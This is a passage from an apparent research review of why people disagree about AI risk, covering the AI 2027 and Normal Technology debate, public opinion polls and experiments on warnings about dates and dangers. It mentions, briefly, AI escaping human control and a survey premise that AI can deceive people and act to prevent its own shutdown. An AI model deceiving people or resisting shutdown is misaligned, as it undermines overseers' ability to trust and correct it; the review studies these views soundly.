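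The published validation doesn't cover such judgments. Two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewed what the models had extracted. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, after improvements, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary, although both reviews used the same 30 summaries. But the 40.1% figure also depends on whether the models correctly decided which premises conflict, what type each conflict is, and which ones are roots. For those steps, the paper reports how often the models agreed with one another.

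Guests who drew many conclusions also count for more, since each conclusion enters many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error. They estimate that causal claims are over-represented by 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.9. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a systematic mistake by the models could still explain the result.

Value conflicts are easy to miss in conversation because people rarely state values they take for granted. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgments, so the finding that values matter little depends partly on how accurate those inferences were. The finding is more believable because the worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration also disagreed mainly about mechanisms and forecasts. In the podcast's debate over AI companions, however, guests disagreed about values more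 often than the number of value judgments would predict. This could be chance, since the debate included only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

### Why premise types don't match the three questions

It is tempting to read the 25.7% for forecasts as disagreement about timing and the 40.1% for causal claims as disagreement about danger. But each type of premise can be about feasibility, timing or danger, as these examples show:

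| | Feasibility | Timing | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Scaling up language models produces general intelligence | Automating AI research speeds up progress | Self-modification defeats guarantees of safety |
| Forecast | No machine will ever match people at all cognitive work | Superintelligence will exist by 2035 | Superintelligent AI will pursue goals nobody intended |
| Current fact | Language models don't learn continuously | AI can now do software tasks that take a person hours | AI agents have broken into other companies' systems |

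The same disagreement can also be classed as a different type of claim depending on its wording. "AI will escape human control" is a forecast, while "greater intelligence leads AI to escape human control" is a causal claim. The models labelled "with existential risks, there is no second chance" as a fact, although it is central to the dispute about danger. So the low figure for current facts doesn't mean that guests agree on every claim in that category.

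The study's lists of causal mechanisms are closer to the three questions. Koçak and colleagues grouped arguments that relied on the same chain of cause and effect. Twelve pessimists made 14 arguments that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and pessimists made 11 arguments that technology is outpacing human oversight. Ten optimists each made one argument that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Optimists made another six arguments that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful, because people design it and it doesn't evolve.

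The 10 optimists and 12 pessimists may not be contradicting each other. The pessimists describe what superintelligence would do, while the optimists argue that it isn't coming soon. The phrase "no credible near-term path" also combines feasibility with timing. Only the argument about drives addresses the pessimists' claims about danger.

Step 3 of the method removes pairs of conclusions that one person could hold together, so some of these exchanges may be among the 18% of pairs that the models removed. Others will have stayed in because the guests' final conclusions conflicted, for instance if one called existential risk overblown and the other called it urgent. The published percentages don't show how often guests were answering different questions. The data are public, so somebody could relabel the 12,761 roots as claims about feasibility, timing, danger or something else.

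### Positions that give separate answers

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject treating AI as something like a separate species, whether in hopeful or frightening visions of the future. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. They replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They wrote that their biggest disagreement was that they expected AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years. After that, AI would be so capable that their opponents' calculations about what it can't do would be irrelevant.

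In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise failed to find any. In November they published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of it concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do faster and at lower cost. With the definition agreed, the two groups could answer each question separately:

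| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build strong AGI? | Yes, and current developments point towards it | Not in a laboratory, for example by scaling up language models. It would need feedback from the real world |
| When? | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) | Not soon. People will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
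| What if it arrived within ten years? | The world would not be normal | The same, and the "normal technology" view would have failed or stopped being useful |
| What would keep it under control? | Alignment is essential, because other controls will probably fail as AI becomes superhuman | Alignment helps, and other controls will help to manage the effects |

The groups agree on the third row, which holds capability and date fixed, so their main disagreement is about whether a laboratory can produce strong AGI and how soon. They also disagree about control, which is part of the question of danger. But we can't tell how far apart they are on danger overall, because "not normal" isn't a probability of catastrophe and the statement gives none for either side.

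The statement also shows that people can agree on a lot without agreeing on timing. Both groups say that nobody has solved alignment for current AI, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and government monitoring for rapid AI progress made in secret.

Some of their shared expectations can already be compared with evidence. They thought AI might outperform human experts on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6.2 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in November 2026 fit this well. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which looks too cautious after AI's mathematical results of 2026.

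When Kapoor and colleagues restated the "normal technology" position in November 2026, they also argued that institutions provide stability but need serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they want to ask how to make testing faster.

They also chart views on two axes: how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. The chart has no axis for danger, so many AI executives share a corner with some of the industry's strongest critics.

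Morris uses different dimensions, though they are fairly close to danger, feasibility and timing: whether a person sees AI as good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they expect it to progress and spread. Morris's chart merges the last two into one axis, giving four narratives called Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. This separates enthusiastic executives from frightened critics, but leaves no place for someone who expects AI to become extremely capable but to take a long time getting there. It also makes Normalcy a view that AI improves slowly, whereas Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

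Morris thinks the Denial narrative contradicts itself, because it combines the claim that AI is ineffective with the claim that AI will do harm by spreading too fast. The two claims are compatible if employers and governments adopt AI before it works. For example, a hospital that relies on an unreliable diagnostic system endangers patients *because* the system is weak. Evidence that AI was improving would weaken this worry about unreliable systems but strengthen a worry about superintelligence.

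Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. But they wrote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. They and Bommasani are now testing whether AI agents can do the kind of open-ended research that self-improvement would need. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

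## What the public believes on each question

Pollsters rarely ask the public about feasibility, timing and danger separately. When they ask for dates, typical answers range from two years to "never", and differences between the questions probably account for much of that range.

### Dates in the earlier American surveys

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that outperform the median person at almost every task that matters to the economy. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* gives the median answers as 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe pooled the answers by the same method as a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the public's forecast reached 50% in 2026 and the researchers' in 2061.

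The researchers had considered a harder milestone, machines that beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the 35-year gap, partly because they had found similar results in a 2017 pilot survey that, they wrote, used the researchers' definition. But the definition they quote from the pilot is a computer as intelligent as an average human, which is a much easier milestone to reach. Changing the milestone also moved AI researchers' own median by 69 years in the 2023 survey, so definitions may explain more of the gap than Zhang and Dafoe allowed.

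In 2023 the Sentience Institute asked Americans when three kinds of AI would exist, deliberately leaving all three undefined. The median answers were two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Most experts use "AGI" to mean something at least roughly human-level, so many respondents probably had a weaker system in mind, perhaps a chatbot that can discuss any subject.

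### Dates in newer polls

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which led a 2023 campaign to pause the training of more powerful AI, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, a poll of 2,000 American adults. Forty-nine percent expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five.

This poll did define its terms, and the full results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) include the descriptions that respondents read. Expert-level AI was described as performing as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks and able to carry out a research project or a multi-year business plan on its own. Superhuman AI was described as far exceeding the best people at almost all cognitive work. But respondents also read the names of companies building such systems,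 and read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. That information may have led people to give earlier dates.

Respondents could also answer "already exists", so some of the 49% may have been judging today's AI rather than making a forecast. High opinions of current systems are fairly common. YouGov found that the share of Americans who think AI is better than humans at thinking is four percentage points larger than the share who think it is worse.

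Swedes gave very different answers a year earlier. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 people between June and October 2024, about a quarter of those invited at random. It asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments, then asked those who said yes when it would happen.

| | Within 10 years | 11 to 20 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
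| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

The 72% of Swedes counted as answering "never" probably include people who think human-level AI is possible but less likely than not. Respondents had to choose between "will" and "will not", so someone who saw a 40% chance would probably have chosen "will not". The question also covered every type of job, including physical ones. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have made respondents more sceptical.

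More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do every job (28%), so at least 5% or so must have expected the first without the second. Those two views are consistent if they thought a machine could outwit everyone but still do some jobs badly, such as nursing or plumbing.

### Why LEAP's public expects slower progress

The members of the public on the LEAP panel tend to be more cautious than its experts. In the first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these examples:

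| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US rideshare trips in autonomous vehicles by the end of 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of the group expecting AI to master FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2030 | 23% | 6% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least equals that of electricity or cars | 63% | 43% |

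Experts' and the public's predictions about the speed of AI progress overlap a great deal. The institute calculated that a randomly chosen expert is only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public.

These results don't necessarily conflict with polls in which half the public expects expert-level AI within two years, because the questions differ. Several of LEAP's questions are about how widely people will use AI, and a person can expect expert-level AI in 2027 but few driverless taxis in 2030. LEAP participants also give numbers for specific, measurable outcomes, while respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll chose a period for a whole class of AI.

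The samples differ too. LEAP's public participants are unusually engaged and may be more careful with forecasts than people who answer a survey by text message. Reweighting them to match the population by age or education wouldn't remove that difference.

The public's caution seems to depend more on the question asked than on who is surveyed. In the study of AI's economic effects, the public considered rapid progress by 2030 somewhat more likely than the economists and superforecasters did. That question described AI's abilities as a whole, as the polls with early dates do.

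*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives a fairer comparison, because AI researchers and members of the public both estimated when AI would have subjective experience. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups, though the public's answers were much more spread out, with a mean of 2179 against the researchers' 2101. The matching medians show that a gap between the public and experts isn't inevitable, but they don't show that the groups agree about AGI, because subjective experience isn't a capability in the sense that AGI is.

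### "Too fast" is not a date

The most common question about timing is whether AI is developing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought so in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64% from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September.

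The surveys report unsure respondents differently, so this variation doesn't show that opinion rose and fell. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure, and 75% of those who gave a view said "too quickly". YouGov's published answers add up to 100% with no unsure respondents.

None of these figures measures when people expect advanced AI. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away can still say AI is moving too fast because of deepfakes or lost jobs, and someone who expects AGI next year may be delighted with the pace. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes a little closer, since a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. But someone whose expected date for AGI moved from 2100 to 2070 could give the same answer.

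In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI development was too fast, but the two parties were about equally likely to want the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

### Extinction, loss of control and general harm

Questions about danger vary even more, so the table quotes the important words where they are available. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports their answers about the future of AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the AP-NORC result.

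| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, June 2025 | AI causing the end of the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 48% |
| Android Central, on the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
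| The same | AI so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore" | 63% very or somewhat likely |
| Bryson Gillette, September to October 2025 | "significant harm to humanity" from advanced AI without proper safeguards | About two-thirds gave a chance of at least 61% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, October 2025 | How risky AI is for society | 48.6% very or extremely risky |
| Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | The government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

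People's concern about extinction doesn't show how likely they think it is. A person can be very concerned about a 2% chance, or unconcerned about a 20% chance they feel unable to change. The table's extinction questions also set no deadline, and they combine the chance that dangerous AI will exist with the chance that it will kill everyone.

Naming AI in the question may not matter much. In another poll, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Anyone who fears that AI will do so should also fear that a technology will, so this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI. The results may be similar because people think of AI when they hear the broader question, or because both questions measure a general unease about technology.

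Some answers are hard to reconcile. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced to control. At least 24% therefore called both outcomes likely. They may have used "somewhat likely" to mean "possible", or agreed with each statement as they read it. Either way, we can't assume that the 53% who thought AI would probably destroy humanity had a settled forecast.

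Bryson Gillette's harm question comes closest to isolating danger, because it assumes that companies develop advanced AI. But it also assumes that they do so without proper safeguards, which makes harm sound likely by definition. It doesn't measure how much harm people expect with the safeguards they think companies will use. About half of respondents expected developers to move quickly with minimal safeguards.

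### What a calm answer leaves open

Suppose a pollster asks "How worried are you about AI?" and someone replies "Not very". Any of these beliefs could lie behind the answer:

- Nobody will ever build an AI powerful enough to do serious harm.
- Such an AI will arrive, but not for a century.
- It will arrive soon, and people will keep it under control.
- It could well be disastrous, but worrying won't help.

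Answers that express worry about AI are just as ambiguous. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 63% of respondents were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, but only 16% about the end of the human race. Most people who say they are very worried about AI could therefore be thinking of something other than extinction.

The Swedish survey offers some evidence that calm people have different reasons. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to sort respondents into three groups by their answers about benefits and harms. Members of the largest group, 47% of the sample, had a 21% chance of expecting mass unemployment. In the smallest group, 11% of the sample, the chance was 8%. Both were calm about jobs, but 96% of the larger group expected AI to produce medical breakthroughs, compared with 33% of the smaller one. The larger group apparently thought AI would be powerful and mostly beneficial,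 while the smaller group doubted that it would change much at all. (The remaining 42% mostly expected medical breakthroughs and serious harms together.)

The same data give a rough idea of how many people might be calm about superintelligence because they doubt that AI can be so capable. Since 72% said AI would never do every job and 66% said uncontrollable superintelligence would never exist, at least 38% must have said both, which is more than half of those who gave the second answer. Their doubt about jobs may not be why they are calm, and it is partly about physical work, but the overlap means we can't read the 66% as confidence in human control.

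None of these polls gives people who aren't worried a list of reasons to choose from. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) comes closest. It reports a daily survey that asks Americans whether they support further development of AI and invites them to explain their answer. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the survey's first 30 days, in spring 2024, to 0.46 in the last 30 days of published results, in May 2026. People may have come to expect AI sooner or to think it more dangerous, but some of the written answers mention its use of utilities such as electricity, which is unrelated to timing or danger.

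### Whether the public is more worried than experts

Zhang and Dafoe asked a better question about danger than most later pollsters because theirs set aside doubts about feasibility. They told people to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could exist one day, and asked what its long-run effect on humanity would be. 34% expected a harmful effect, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and might lead to extinction. A little over a quarter expected a good effect, and 18% didn't know.

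AI researchers in the 2016 survey gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9%, while 12% of the public selected it as the outcome they expected. These figures are not directly comparable, because someone who sees a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome would probably not select it as the one they expect. Zhang and Dafoe therefore converted both sets of answers to a scale from −2 to +2. The public averaged −0.17 and the researchers +0.08, so the public was more pessimistic, but both groups were near the middle.

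More recent surveys also found experts more optimistic than the public about AI's general effects. In LEAP's Wave 8, most experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) found that more of the public expected a negative effect on society than a positive one over the same length of time. Experience with AI may explain part of the gap. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to benefit society, compared with 26% of all respondents, though people who like AI are also more likely to use it.

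The gap can disappear or reverse when the question is about a particular harm. In LEAP's Wave 9, the public gave a much lower probability than experts did that AI would cause a single very deadly or costly event by 2050. Imagining the Digital Future found that the public was more pessimistic than experts about AI's effects on creativity, curiosity and decision-making by 2035, but experts were somewhat more worried about trust in shared values. The public may be less likely than experts to think AI will become powerful enough to cause a major accident, but more doubtful that ordinary people will benefit from it. These polls can't confirm that, because they don't record both beliefs for each person.

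### Whether people who expect AI soon worry more

The Swedish survey comes close to directly testing whether people who expect advanced AI sooner are also more worried about it. Among respondents who gave dates for both developments being compared, those who expected AI to do every job sooner also expected mass unemployment sooner (a correlation of 0.41) and uncontrollable superintelligence sooner (0.70). But they also expected better living standards sooner (0.57), so much of the pattern may reflect general beliefs about how fast change will come. The correlations also leave out everyone who answered "never", and they don't show whether people who give early dates are more likely to expect harm at all.

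Bryson Gillette compared groups of people rather than individuals. The firm scored respondents on how accurately they judged what AI can already do.

| Score | Expect expert-level AI | Expect superhuman AI | Call possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (24% of the sample) | 86% | 77% | 79% |
| Moderate (61%) | 74% | 66% | 65% |
| Low (15%) | 59% | 54% | 48% |

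Groups that were more confident that advanced AI would arrive were also more likely to take extinction seriously. But the score depended partly on recognising that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so some link with concern was built in. People who *called themselves* advanced or expert in AI didn't fit the pattern. Only 59% of them expected superhuman AI, and they were unusually likely to support unrestricted development. People who didn't expect superhuman AI may have thought that either technical obstacles or governments would prevent it, so their answers mix two questions.

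Other surveys could provide a better test. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about their worry over AI, the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years, and the chance of greater-than-human intelligence, so its individual responses could show how these beliefs are correlated. Jones publishes individual responses but doesn't ask for dates. His survey reaches 11 new people a day, so if he added one question about dates, it would take about ten weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1 between those dates and support. Pollsters have so far hardly tested whether members of the public disagree mainly about feasibility, timing or danger.

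## How messages about dates and dangers affect concern and policy support

Polls record what people already believe. To learn whether hearing about an earlier date or a worse danger would change their minds, researchers have to give different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers.

### One threat with three dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how predicted arrival dates for AI affect concern and policy support in an experiment with 2,440 American adults. The *Journal of Politics* published the results as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts thought advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another 2030, and the third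 2060. A control group read no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on several policies.

Earlier dates generally didn't increase worry about job loss. They also didn't raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that reading any of the warnings raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't change policy preferences.

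Only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account from UC Merced, Menon's university. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent upheaval, but they didn't test how credible people found each date. We also can't conclude that the distant date worried people more than the near ones, because similar effects could produce this result if one fell just above the threshold for significance and the others just below it.

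The sample was too small for a finding of "no effect" to rule out a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing one dated group with the control group would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points in support for a policy that half the public supports. Combining the three dated groups lowers the detectable difference to about 6.5 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect on policy support, but it could easily have missed an effect of three or four points.

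The short warnings also had little effect on when people expected job losses, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of reading such warnings than about the effects of believing them. Someone who came to expect mass automation within two years might well demand new policies.

Menon and Zhang also did not test messages about human extinction. Most people know someone who has lost a job, and governments have familiar ways to help. Neither is true of extinction, so people might react more strongly to a predicted date for it, or might dismiss it altogether.

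Americans have also become more worried about AI since March 2024, so a warning about 2030 might get a different response today. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that the share of workers who fear technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* describes a similar rise in worry about job loss, based on a June 2026 survey.

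Earlier research on automation found mixed results. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) reports three experiments by Zhang in which raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. But Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* found that workers' policy preferences do depend on how likely they think they are to lose their own jobs to automation. Massimo Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

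People may respond more to a threat to their own jobs than to a forecast for the whole economy, which would reconcile these findings. Menon and Zhang's vignettes gave a date for the whole economy, and readers had to decide whether it applied to them.

Information can also calm people. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on the likely effects of automation. Participants became less concerned, though their response depended on their prior beliefs.

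### Existential warnings and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested critics' claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either all about existential threats, all about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. A control group read none.

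Hoes and Gilardi kept the number of headlines the same and had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. They then measured three things:

- Capability: how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm.
- Likelihood: how likely the harm is within the next ten years.
- Impact: how significant the harm would be if it happened.

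The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Those are small but fairly consistent effects. (On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.)

If the critics were right, reading about existential threats should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The best evidence of such a drop came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised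 ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on the five-point scale.

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or misinformation. But governments, funders and newspapers have limited money and space, so they could neglect present harms even if readers still care about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes effects on individuals from effects on institutions, and leaves the institutional question open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites evidence that policymakers have not ignored current harms as interest in existential risk has grown, and finds the claim that existential risk distracts from those harms largely unsupported.

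The headlines differed in the implied date of the harm as well as its severity, because immediate harms are happening now and existential ones lie in the future. The likelihood question also combines timing with danger because it has a ten-year limit.

### Messages that compete with one another

A person can rate every harm highly, so ratings don't show which harm would move them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey in which 1,063 Americans chose between 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average.

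Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and his colleagues think that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their results fit the last explanation better than the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a large scale, but they outperformed messages about inequality. In focus groups, the theme of children reminded participants of real cases in which a child had died.

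But Trippenbach and colleagues also describe existential risk as a "long-term" threat. If their messages gave readers that impression, people may have rejected the distance, the abstractness or the claim itself. A better test would cross the date with the danger:

| | By 2030 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | "AI could replace most office workers by 2030" | "AI could replace most office workers by 2070" |
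| Extinction | "AI could cause human extinction by 2030" | "AI could cause human extinction by 2070" |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of the date, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the danger. Menon and Zhang tested something like the top row. Comparing a message about jobs with one about extinction can't show the rest, because the date and the danger both change at once.

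The scores are also relative, so some theme has to come last. Because the study had no group that read no messages, the scores can't show whether a warning about extinction makes people more willing to act than no message would. Most of the team works for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and the ranking is useful for that purpose because a campaign with room for one message would probably do better with one about jobs.

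### An hour of argument

Field's test of short texts on AI risk found no clear effect on experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports the results of a longer event, held at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

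Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose between wide ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
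|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers' views changed most. This may be because the others had already heard the arguments, or because newcomers were more inclined to agree with a confident speaker. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker is one of the paper's two authors.

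The survey asked people to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so nobody should have given a low estimate just because they expected governments to step in. But the question had no date and didn't assume that anyone would build superintelligence, so a person whose estimate rose may have become convinced that such AI is possible, or that it is dangerous.

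Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement was already so high that there was little room for a larger rise. Agreeing with the statement also doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy, since someone can consider reducing the risk a global priority and still oppose every law that would restrict AI companies.

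The table compares the studies so far.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Did the implied date change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | The year | The threat, which was job loss | Yes, deliberately |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Existential threats, immediate harms or benefits | Number and style of headlines | Yes, between present and future harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | The theme | Roughly the length of the message | Probably |
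| The Harvard event | An hour of argument | The audience and the questions | Unknown, because the survey asked for no dates |

### Which beliefs predict policy support

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They first asked about respondents' knowledge and expectations. In the control group, 66% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next five years, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

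The other participants read a statement by an invented politician, who predicted higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, and fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic version. In the balanced version, the politician said the future was uncertain and could bring both. The table shows how much each version changed people's answers, in percentage points.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
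|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses in their reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

People's beliefs about AI's effects on jobs therefore seem to influence whether they want the government to act. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention even though it expressed uncertainty, so a politician may not need to sound sure of disaster to win support for a response.

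However, each politician also promised policies that matched their forecast. The optimist promised to promote AI, the pessimist to protect workers, and the balanced politician to do both. Some participants may have wanted intervention because they had just read an appealing promise of it, whatever they thought of the forecast.

Beliefs predicted support for specific policies less well. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Support for robot taxes matched the arguments more closely and was higher among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one.

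The statements mostly affected people who had started with the opposite view. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. The effects also varied by country. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but the 2.7-point increase in Germany was not statistically significant.

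About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people and found that the groups no longer differed on policy. Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, so other news may have erased the statements' effect. Still, a message that stops working within two months is unlikely to change a law unless people keep hearing it.

People's stated intentions are a poor guide to their actions. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but about 3% did. Trippenbach and colleagues also relied on what people said would make them act, so their themes might rank differently if measured by real signatures.

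Other studies measure beliefs without trying to change them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyses 14,239 observations, perceived risk predicted regulatory preferences much better than political ideology did. The Canadian study *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* groups 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 of their constituents by what they think AI does to firms, consumers and workers. Politicians most often think that AI complements workers, and they favour long-term policies. Citizens are more likely to think that it replaces workers, and they prefer protection against short-term harm. These gaps remain after adjustment for differences in the make-up of the two samples.

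This looks like evidence that beliefs about AI's effects, such as whether it replaces or complements workers, shape policy preferences. But expected dates could explain part of it. Someone who thinks AI will take jobs next year has good reason to want protection now, while someone who expects the same losses in 2050 can favour education. Politicians' jobs might also incline them towards long-term plans, whatever they believe about AI. Values matter too, since the economists and members of the public surveyed by Karger and colleagues had similar forecasts but very different views on guaranteed jobs.

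### When a policy should depend on the date

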